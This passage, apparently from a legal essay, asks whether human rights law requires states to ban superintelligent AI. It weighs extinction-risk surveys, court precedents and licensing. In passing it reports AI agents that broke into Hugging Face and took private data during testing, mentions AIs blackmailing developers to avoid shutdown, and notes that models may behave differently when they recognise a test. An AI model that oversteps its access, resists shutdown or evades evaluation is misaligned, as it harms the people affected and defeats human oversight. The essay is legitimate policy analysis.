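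Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provide the more independent evidence. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about 400,000 dollars. They spent six days on the company's premises, and almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, so they did not investigate the earlier incidents in training. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. A court could accept their main findings but should not treat their report as a full history.

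### What experts think the probability is

The best-known evidence about extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times. It published its latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 addresses who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

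The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave much higher figures. In the 2023 survey, which used the same question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest survey, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

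If AI researchers as a group are roughly right, the risk is enormous. No regulator would license a power station with a 10% chance of killing everyone. But lawyers have several reasons to be careful with the 10% figure.

The survey question combines extinction and disempowerment, so the answers do not separate them, but the law treats them differently. Extinction plainly engages the right to life. Disempowerment could mean that people survive but no longer control their future, which would be a disaster for self-government but not obviously a breach of a duty to protect life.

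The low response rate also leaves room for bias, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes part of the gap between this and the researchers' estimate to who chose to attend. AI Impacts replies to critics in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its method is because they misunderstand it. It also thinks it reached too few people at the leading companies, who now publish less in the venues it recruited from.

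The researchers disagree far more than the median suggests. Their answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That paper asked 241 language models a similar question, but their answers give a court little additional evidence because the models learned from what people had already written.

In a smaller, more recent survey, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 whether a self-improving system could be a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. These results are compatible, because someone can expect a technology to turn out well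 and still think it dangerous.

Individual experts have given higher figures, but often for different events:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
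- The same paper cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Williams's estimate is unusually relevant to a legal duty because it concerns what would happen if governments did nothing. But it is one employee's opinion, and the paper's source for it is a news report.

### What developers have said

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models are capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible.

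Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An Anthropic employee who leads one of its safety teams then publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

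Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the leading AI laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he found absurdly high. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative, with many from safety teams. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some informed people fear extinction, but they don't show how common that fear is.

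A government could point to more reassuring statements, such as the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for one of its models in September 2026. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The rating deserves some weight because Anthropic can run tests that outsiders cannot, but the company was judging its own product, and a low risk from one model is weak evidence about the risk from a superintelligence.

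Risk disclosures to investors are less useful to a claimant. In its 2024 annual report, for example, Microsoft warned that problems with AI could cause it reputational harm, competitive harm or liability. Securities law requires companies to describe dangers to the investment, so the omission of extinction from such a list is not evidence for or against that risk.

### What governments know

Official statements matter because the European test depends on what the authorities knew or ought to have known. The British and American governments had both acknowledged an existential risk from AI by the end of 2023.

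The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has since repeated the warning to governments, telling the Security Council in September 2025 that "the window is closing to shape AI" (UN News, 2025). In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

The clearest warning from a human rights official came on 7 September 2026 in *HRC63*, Türk's (2026) opening statement to the UN Human Rights Council as High Commissioner for Human Rights. He said he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He considers an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He asked for independent verification and for "red lines" agreed by the countries that host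 AI companies or belong to their supply chains. Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports that his office also named more ordinary risks, including disruption to services, communications and democratic systems.

Türk's speech does not bind any state, and he did not claim that the right to life already requires red lines. The speech is also weak evidence that the danger exists, because he relied on statements by people in the industry. It matters legally because it gave governments notice of the danger, especially those that had never acknowledged it themselves.

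A government may still examine such warnings and reasonably reject them, so the quality of the opposing arguments matters.

### The sceptics' case

The best-developed opposing argument is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades. Even when researchers invent a powerful method quickly, companies must still turn it into products, and people and institutions must reorganise their work around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes could kill people, because hospitals, airlines and power companies want proof that a system works.

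Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system can be extremely good at intellectual tasks and still have little influence unless people give it money, access and authority. They think people can keep control with familiar methods, such as limiting access, monitoring systems and installing automatic cut-offs. A system that interpreted its instructions in absurd and dangerous ways would usually fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

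In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They think governments should study it while making society better able to withstand many kinds of accident and attack. They oppose trying to keep the technology in a few hands, partly because a few large targets would make society more fragile.

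Slow adoption offers little protection against events like the Hugging Face incident, in which agents obtained access that nobody had given them. It occurred during an internal test, before any cautious hospital or airline could reject the system. But the incident also partly supports the essay, because OpenAI had left ordinary safeguards switched off, and switching them on seems to help. A defender of the essay could fairly call it a serious security failure of a familiar kind.

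Slow forecasts also support the sceptics' case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If these forecasts are right, there is more time to prepare than the 10 to 15 years that led the UN Human Rights Committee to excuse Australia.

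Such dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, though. In the AI Impacts survey, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions sound almost equivalent, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers differ by 56 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes evidence, from a small set of predictions, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. In AI Impacts' surveys, however, the predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

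There is no agreed way to calculate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that the usual methods all fail. Insurers estimate the risk of fire from past fires, but AI has never caused an extinction. Engineers can use the physics of steel to calculate when a bridge will collapse, but no equivalent theory predicts what a superintelligence would do. That leaves personal judgement, and experts' judgements range from impossible to certain. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

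The lack of a method for estimating the probability is a good reason for a court to reject any particular figure, but it does not show that the probability is low. A government that raises this objection to a claimant's estimate of 10% cannot then rely on its own confidence that the risk is negligible.

### Which threshold each kind of AI meets

Today's general-purpose AI meets the looser tests, but only for limited dangers. Since July 2026, governments have been able to foresee that agents might break into computer systems without being told to, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people. Such an attack is plausibly a "reasonably foreseeable" threat under General Comment 36. It would become a "real and immediate risk" under *Osman* only if officials learned that a particular system was endangering particular people. None of the evidence suggests that the products now on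 sale could threaten a population by themselves.

A court would first have to decide whether AGI already exists. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of the researchers said that it does, while 52.4% thought that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Matching a skilled person is not dangerous in itself, since the world already has many millions of skilled people. The main fear is that AGI could automate AI research and so produce something much more capable. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named this as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the laboratory staff were.

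AGI therefore probably meets the seabed tribunal's standard of "plausible indications of potential risks", and it is arguably a foreseeable threat. It would be harder to show that the danger is "sufficiently ascertainable", as the European Court required in the Italian waste case, because much of it depends on what AGI might lead to.

Superintelligence could do the most harm, but the direct evidence about it is the weakest. There is still a good case that the harm is reasonably foreseeable, because many qualified researchers publish accounts of how superintelligence could kill people and governments have acknowledged the possibility. For the same reasons, the danger would probably meet the standard suggested by the German constitutional court's remarks in the collider case.

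The danger from general AI does not satisfy the *Osman* test, partly because it is not immediate on most forecasts. But in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A court would need more than one expert's warning to call the danger immediate, but it could order the government to explain why it disagreed with him. A government that had studied the evidence and sided with Narayanan and Kapoor could give a respectable answer.

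## When a duty to protect becomes a duty to prohibit

If a court accepts that general AI is dangerous enough to trigger the duty to protect life, the government must act, but an advocate of a ban still has to establish premise 3, that nothing less would be enough. Courts have occasionally held that a state must forbid something, mostly when the act was itself a grave wrong and a weaker remedy had already failed the victim. More often they have set a minimum or a goal and let the government decide how to meet it.

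### How much choice a state has

The European Court of Human Rights gives states a degree of latitude, called the margin of appreciation, that varies with the subject. States usually get more latitude on technical questions, on conflicts between competing interests and on matters where European countries disagree. They get less when an essential part of someone's life is at stake, or when most of Europe has settled on the same answer. For general AI, the risk to people's lives supports a narrower margin, but the question is highly technical and European governments have no common policy on superintelligence, which both support a wider one.

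Governments can have wide discretion over whether to ban even a product proven to kill. In *Wöckel v. Germany* (1998), a non-smoker complained that Germany had not banned tobacco advertising or smoking in public places. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court, rejected the case, partly because European countries had taken different approaches to tobacco.

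German judges reach similar results through the minimum-protection test. When a citizen complains about something the state has done, a court can order it to stop. When the complaint is that the state failed to protect someone, it could usually have acted in many ways, so the Federal Constitutional Court describes duties of protection as "essentially unspecified". In *Neubauer* (2021), a climate case, it restated when it will find a breach. The state must have:

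- taken no precautionary measures at all;
- adopted measures that are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the required level of protection; or
- adopted measures that fall significantly short of it.

The last ground is the most useful to an advocate of a ban, because a measure can do some good and still fall significantly short. But the advocate has to show that every alternative to a ban fails on one of these grounds, while a government with a licensing law only has to show that its law is not plainly deficient.

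In 2013 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear complaints that the constitution required the state to ban lethal sporting guns rather than just license them. Campaigners brought the complaints after a 17-year-old killed 15 people in and around Winnenden in March 2009 with a pistol his father owned as a sports shooter. The weapons law already required owners to get a licence, prove their reliability and store their guns securely, and the judges did not think these rules plainly inadequate.

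An advocate of an AI ban could fairly say that guns are different because parliament can tighten the rules after licensing fails and people die, as the German parliament did within months of the Winnenden shooting. The first failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to do so. The same court said in the collider case that worse harms trigger the duty at lower probabilities, so it might well demand stricter rules for AI than for guns. It would still ask whether a stricter licence could protect people as well as a ban.

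### Duties to criminalise

The best precedents for a duty to prohibit come from crimes against the person. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), Y was a girl with a mental disability who lived in a private care home. The day after her sixteenth birthday, the director's son-in-law forced her to have sex with him. For the offence that best fitted the facts, Dutch law required a victim of her age to file the complaint herself. She was not capable of filing it and nobody else could do so for her, so the man escaped prosecution.

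The Dutch government argued that Y could sue him for damages. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that states may normally choose how to protect people from one another, but held that civil law was insufficient here. The judges wrote that "effective deterrence is indispensable in this area" and thought that only criminal law could provide it. They also noted that the Netherlands already used criminal law against sexual assault in general, but had left a gap for people in Y's position.

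In *M.C. v. Bulgaria* (2003), the court went further and specified what the ban had to cover. A 14-year-old girl said that two men had raped her. Prosecutors dropped the case because they found too little evidence that the men had used force or threats. The court found a trend in other countries' laws towards defining rape by the absence of consent. It held that states must punish and effectively prosecute every non-consensual sexual act, whether or not the victim physically resisted.

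*Siliadin v. France* (2005) concerned a Togolese girl who had come to France at 15. A couple in Paris made her look after their children and home for several years, about 15 hours a day, without pay or days off. French courts eventually awarded her compensation, but the couple escaped conviction because French law had no specific offence of slavery or servitude and the judges disagreed about how to read the narrower offences that existed. The European court held that compensation was not enough and that states must make it a crime to keep someone in servitude.

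A criminal ban was the only adequate measure in these cases because the forbidden act was itself the violation. A regulator could not have made servitude acceptable by licensing it with conditions on the employer's conduct. The victim's own experience also showed the judges that a civil claim, the weaker remedy, had not protected her. Other European countries already treated such acts as crimes, so the court was holding the state to a shared standard.

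Superintelligence fits this pattern poorly. Training a model is not in itself a wrong against anyone, although an advocate might answer that building a machine nobody can control already takes away people's control over their own safety. Licensing has no record of failure either, since no country has tried to license superintelligence. The advocate could reasonably reply that trying it is too dangerous, but a court would then have to predict that licensing would fail, whereas the earlier judges only had to observe that the civil remedy had failed. There is also no shared standard to enforce, because the British and American bills are still only proposals.

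The European court does not always require states to use criminal law, even when someone has died. In *Calvelli and Ciglio v. Italy* (2002), a baby died two days after birth, and the prosecution of the doctor ran out of time. The parents had accepted compensation from the insurers. The court found no violation, because a civil remedy can be enough when nobody caused the death intentionally. The court is stricter about dangerous industries. In *Öneryıldız*, the rubbish-tip case, it said states should prosecute officials who fully realised the danger to life and still failed to act. A similar rule for AI would support criminal penalties for recklessness in a laboratory or a ministry, but would not require the state to outlaw the research.

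### What changed in Germany between 1975 and 1993

The German abortion judgments are unusual because the same court considered the same duty twice and accepted different means the second time. In 1975, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law on early abortions. It said that parliament could normally choose how to protect unborn life, but that in an extreme case parliament had to use the criminal law if nothing else could protect it. The court allowed exceptions for cases such as rape, danger to the woman's health and severe hardship. Two judges dissented, arguing that constitutional rights exist to restrain the state and that the majority had turned one into a reason for the state to punish people.

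After reunification, parliament had to merge West German law with East Germany's more permissive law. In 1992 it made abortion lawful in the first twelve weeks if the woman had received counselling. In 1993 the court struck down this provision too, holding that abortion had to remain unlawful in principle. But it allowed the state not to punish a woman who had received counselling, and to leave the final decision to her. The judges accepted parliament's view that early in a pregnancy the state would protect unborn life better with the woman's cooperation than by threatening her. They applied the minimum-protection test, and told parliament to monitor whether the new approach worked and to correct it if it did not.

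People disagree deeply about whether either judgment was right. The judgments matter for premise 3 because the duty stayed the same while the court's view of the necessary means changed. In 1975 the court thought that protection required the threat of punishment, and in 1993 it accepted that a different method might work better. The claim that only a ban would protect people adequately is a prediction about what works, so a parliament with good evidence may reach a different view.

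The 1993 judgment also distinguished between declaring something unlawful and punishing it. A state that concluded nobody should build a superintelligence could make building one unlawful but enforce the ban without prison sentences, for example by revoking a company's licence or cutting off its supply of chips.

### How far courts went on climate change

Climate cases resemble the AI problem more than cases about crime do, because the harmful activity is also useful, the worst harm is still to come, and private companies cause much of the danger. In three of these climate cases, judges had to decide how specific they could be in telling governments what to do.

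Dutch judges were the most specific. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for doing too little to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The figure came from a 2007 report by the UN's climate panel, which indicated that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40% for a reasonable chance of keeping warming below two degrees. Governments had repeatedly endorsed that range, and the Netherlands had once planned a 30% cut. Since the government could not explain why less would be enough, the court held it to the bottom of the range but left the choice of measures to the government and parliament.

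*Urgenda* shows that a court can enforce a numerical target if governments and scientists have already agreed on one. No such target exists for AI. If states endorsed a capability limit of the kind OpenAI has proposed, and a European government then abandoned it without explanation, a judge would have a similar standard to enforce.

In *Neubauer*, young people and others argued that Germany's climate law did not protect their lives and health. The law required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 and aimed for net-zero emissions by 2050. The Federal Constitutional Court found no breach of the duty to protect. Two studies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51% or 52.2% by 2030, but the judges thought the government still had time to make up the difference. Scientific uncertainty about how much warming was tolerable also gave parliament more freedom to choose its target.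 A government could use this part of the ruling to defend a moderate AI policy.

The court did rule out two approaches. A strategy that reduced emissions without aiming for climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, because warming stops only when net emissions do. Relying entirely on adaptation, such as flood defences and cooler cities, would be completely inadequate. An advocate of an AI ban could try to argue that slowing the development of superintelligence, like reducing emissions without a final target, only delays the catastrophe. But this argument assumes that people will never learn to control a superintelligence, which nobody can show in the way physicists can show that emissions have to reach net zero.

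The complainants won on another ground. The law allowed such high emissions before 2030 that they would use up most of what Germany could still emit, leaving drastic cuts for after 2030. Nearly everything people do still involves some emissions, so those cuts could severely restrict their freedom, and the law contained too few precautions against this. The court therefore held that parliament had violated the complainants' future freedoms. Parliament responded the same year by setting targets of a 65% emissions cut by 2030 and climate neutrality by 2045.

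One can adapt this reasoning to AI. If a state lets companies develop ever more powerful systems without limits, it may later have to impose emergency measures, such as seizing data centres or monitoring everyone who owns advanced chips, that would restrict people far more than early rules would. But the German judges could rely on an estimated carbon budget and a separate constitutional article on protecting the environment, and there is no equivalent of either for AI. The argument also supports acting early more than it supports any particular measure.

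The European Court of Human Rights took an intermediate position in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that the government was failing to protect them from the effects of climate change, including heatwaves. By 16 votes to 1, the court found a violation of Article 8, the right to private and family life. It gave states little discretion over whether to commit to fighting climate change and set adequate targets, but wide discretion over how to meet them. States must have a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, a carbon budget or equivalent limit, interim targets and a way of checking and updating them. Switzerland's framework had gaps and the country had missed an earlier target, but the court did not tell it which measures to adopt.

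A claimant could ask for an equivalent framework for AI. The government would have to say what level of danger it would tolerate, appoint a body to measure how close developers were to that level, and explain what it would do if they reached it. Many governments could not meet that demand today. However, none of the three climate courts outlawed a product or an industry. An advocate of a ban would object that superintelligence, unlike a country's emissions, cannot be cut by a quarter. If the danger starts at a particular threshold, the only useful target is to stay below it, so a serious framework would need to set a limit. The state would still choose whether to enforce that limit through a ban or through licences.

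### A treaty duty to consider a ban

The Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, mentions bans directly. Under Article 16(4), each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with those values.

This duty is much weaker than a duty to ban. A party has to assess whether a ban is needed, but it could do so carefully and still decide against one. The duty arises only for uses that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and even then the party can choose "other appropriate measures". The duty also covers only "uses" of AI, while the main proposals on superintelligence aim to stop people from building it.

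The first public draft, from June 2022, would have provided for a full or partial ban on AI systems with unacceptable risks that no other measures could mitigate. The negotiators dropped those categories of risk early on. Their discussions were confidential, so outsiders can't say exactly why, but the change makes it hard to argue that Article 16(4) implies a duty to ban.

The exemptions matter even more for superintelligence. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model outside the convention until it began such tests. The convention would plausibly cover the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took private data, but a government might learn of tests like these only afterwards.

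States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. National defence is outside its scope, so the convention would not cover a superintelligence project run by an army. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, especially the one for most private-sector activities, to limit the convention's effect. The private-sector exemption is only partial, because each party must still address the risks that companies create, though it may choose its own measures. The EU has said it will do this through the AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in its territory.

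None of these exemptions weakens other treaties. Article 21 preserves parties' existing human rights obligations, so a European state could not use the research exemption as a defence to a claim under the right to life. Article 22 lets states give people more protection than the convention requires, so they can ban superintelligence.

The convention was not in force in October 2026. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it had 21 signatories by then, including Britain and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention takes effect at least three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states, so it cannot take effect before 2027.

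Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the delay, suggests that signing helps governments' reputations but that they may be wary of what follows ratification. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties would interpret it and could gradually develop common expectations. Until then, signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Allowing a company to continue AI research would hardly do that, given the research exemption.

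### Reporting, licensing and a capability ban

The minimum-protection test gives different results for different measures, and for different kinds of AI. Suppose a government chose one of three policies.

The lightest measure would be a duty to report incidents, which the EU already imposes on developers of models with systemic risks. The United States has taken a voluntary approach. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), three federal agencies published ten practices in October 2026 for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The White House also called on companies to disclose such incidents immediately.

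Mandatory reporting and ordinary laws against hacking might together just meet the minimum for AI products already on sale. As the only protection against superintelligence, they would probably be completely inadequate, for much the same reason that flood defences alone would be inadequate against climate change. Officials would learn about a loss of control after it had happened. Companies can also report only what they notice, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had gone public. Voluntary practices are weaker still, because *Öneryıldız* requires rules that compel the people running a dangerous activity to take practical steps.

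A stronger policy would be to license training in stages. A company could train a model up to a set level, but would need independent testing and the regulator's permission to train it further. The regulator would give permission only if the tests showed that the developers could still control the system. This closely follows the list of rules in *Öneryıldız*, and the Winnenden decision suggests that a court would be reluctant to find it inadequate.

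Whether a staged licence would work depends on facts nobody has established. The tests have to detect dangerous abilities even if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The stages have to be small enough that a model cannot go from harmless to uncontrollable between two of them. The regulator has to be willing to refuse a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If experts showed that any of these conditions would fail, the licence would look more like a formality, and a court could reasonably find that it fell significantly short of what the duty to protect requires.

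The strictest policy would ban anyone from developing AI above a set level of capability. Such a ban would go further than the duty requires for today's products and probably for AGI, unless evidence showed that AGI itself would soon get out of control. For superintelligence, the ban would easily meet the duty's minimum requirement, at least in theory.

A capability ban shares a weakness with licensing, because somebody has to find out what a system can do before they know whether it exceeds the legal threshold. If a law defines a superintelligence by its ability to disable the army, nobody can safely check for that ability by building the system and watching. The law would need an earlier warning sign, such as a score on a test of hacking skill or the amount of computing power used in training. If the regulator cannot trust such signs for licensing, it cannot fully trust them for a ban either.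 The legislature could reduce this problem by setting the threshold very low, but a licensing law could refuse permission at an equally low threshold.

### Whether only a ban is adequate

Advocates of a ban have a stronger argument than these comparisons might suggest, because nobody has a proven method for controlling a machine far more capable than people. Engineers improve most technologies by learning from accidents, but a superintelligence that escaped control might do irreversible harm the first time. A regulator that licensed such systems would therefore have to be right in every case. On this view, licensing is unsuitable in principle, because it assumes that some applicant could meet conditions that nobody knows how to meet.

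In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece from September 2026, Miotti says that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that governments must forbid superintelligence worldwide. He would still allow AI for defence, science and economic competition. His claim about slowing down is too strong. If the problem is that researchers have not yet found a way to control such systems, slower development gives them more time to look for one. Slowing down may well be inadequate by itself, since the extra time is useless if companies go ahead without such a method when it runs out, but a pause that ended only once researchers had found a reliable method would avoid this problem.

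The main reply in defence of licensing is that it could stop exactly the same systems as a prohibition. Under a standard as strict as the one in *Kalkar*, a regulator would probably have to refuse every application until someone showed that a superintelligence would be safe. Building without a licence would normally be a crime, as it is with nuclear reactors, so criminal law would deter people with either approach.

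On that reading, the two policies differ mainly in who can change the rule and how easily. A regulator can approve a system when the science improves, whereas lifting a statutory ban would require parliament to pass a new law. Supporters of licensing see this flexibility as an advantage, because a permanent ban could outlast the reason for it. The main danger, according to supporters of a ban, is that officials may approve a system too early because ministers who want growth press them to, or because they depend on the companies for expertise. Parliament can also repeal a ban under pressure, but it has to do so in public and by a vote.

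This is a good political argument for putting the rule in a statute, but a weaker legal one, because courts do not usually assume that a regulator will break its own rules. A claimant would do better with evidence, such as a history of the regulator granting approvals against the advice of its own scientists. Even Miotti's 2023 draft treaty contained an element of conditional approval, since an international agency could lift its ban.

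Miskolczi, a Hungarian prosecutor who helped write his country's criminal code, argues in *Human futures in the age of Artificial General Intelligence* that neither approach would work. He thinks that curiosity, greed and the desire for power will lead people to build AGI in secret even if the law forbids it, and that legal systems share too few values for states to agree on a common prohibition. He would prefer to recognise advanced AI systems as legal persons and teach them to behave well. If he is right that bans are useless, premise 3 fails, because a duty to protect life does not oblige a state to adopt a measure that protects nobody.

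But a law can be useful even if some people break it. States punish rape even though some people still commit it, and the judges in *X and Y* required criminal law because it deters assault, without expecting it to prevent every case. Training a frontier model also takes huge data centres and many skilled staff, so it is harder to hide than most crimes. Rivals abroad are a separate problem. Miskolczi's alternative depends on people reliably teaching a superintelligence to behave well, which is close to the unsolved control problem.

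The precedents support a duty to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence more readily than a duty to do so through a ban. If a European government had no law that could stop a company from building such a system, and the danger met the threshold in premise 2, a court could order the government to create one. The government could then comply with either a ban or a strict licensing system. A duty to prohibit would become much more definite if a company applied for a licence to build a superintelligence without credible evidence that anyone could control it. The regulator would probably have to refuse. If it approved the project, a claimant could challenge that specific decision instead of asking judges to design a policy for the whole field.

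## Whether one country's ban would protect its people

A country can forbid AI development only where its own law applies. Companies elsewhere could continue, and a superintelligence that escaped control abroad could still kill people at home. A state can hardly owe its people a measure that fails to protect them, so advocates of a ban have to show that a national ban would protect them at least somewhat.

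How much a national ban would protect people depends partly on where the developers are. A ban in a country without large AI laboratories would change little directly. An American ban would stop many of the leading projects, but developers elsewhere might soon catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also estimate that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, and support a worldwide ban.

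### The argument for building first

Some people think a ban would make a country less safe, because falling behind in AI would leave it vulnerable to countries that were ahead. The US government has largely adopted this view. In January 2025, Executive Order 14179 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 quoted President Trump calling technological dominance "a national security imperative". In September 2026, Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

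These are statements of policy, not claims that the law obliges the United States to build general AI. But one can turn them into a legal argument. The state must protect its people and territory from foreign attack. A rival with much more powerful AI could attack or coerce the country, and the only reliable defence is to build such AI first. On this argument, the duty to protect requires building it, and a ban would breach that duty.

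Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's lead would be dangerous because a superintelligence would speed up all military research and might undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. A small lead could also grow quickly. A company with an AI that could do world-class research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies at once. Even if that made overall progress only ten times faster, the company would complete a decade of AI development in a year.

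Yet Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country should not race to build superintelligence first. In their view, a rival's project threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. A government that raced for a monopoly would pose the same threat to its rivals, and they would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would warn the others that it was ready to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, starting with spying and covert tampering, then cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and missiles if nothing else worked. The paper also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the pause, and because a treaty that nobody could verify would be "toothless".

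*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also prefers deterrence to a race, but regards it as more likely to slow AI progress than to halt it permanently. Sabotage could escalate into war, especially if developers became so good at resisting cyberattacks that only missiles would work. Using force might also be illegal, because the UN Charter forbids states to use it against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", wording that would be hard to apply to a data centre that might one day produce a dangerous AI system.

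A court would be no more likely to order a government to build superintelligence than to ban it. The German judges in the Schleyer case left the choice of means to the government even when a kidnapped man's life was at stake. The security argument would be more useful to a government defending its refusal to impose a ban. But it would not excuse a government for leaving its own country's laboratories unsupervised, because a lead over China would not protect people in California if a Californian company lost control of a superintelligence.

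### Whether any state would gain

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, answers the security argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by the defence think tank RUSI. He writes that no state has an interest in anyone developing "a technology that no one can control". Unlike a nuclear weapon, which people control, a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, so winning the race would give the winner nothing. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first, then build a coalition of states for a worldwide ban.

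Miotti makes the same point about the United States in his *Persuasion* essay. Llerena (2023) also argues in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* that if a rogue AGI could destroy humanity, it doesn't matter which state or company builds it first.

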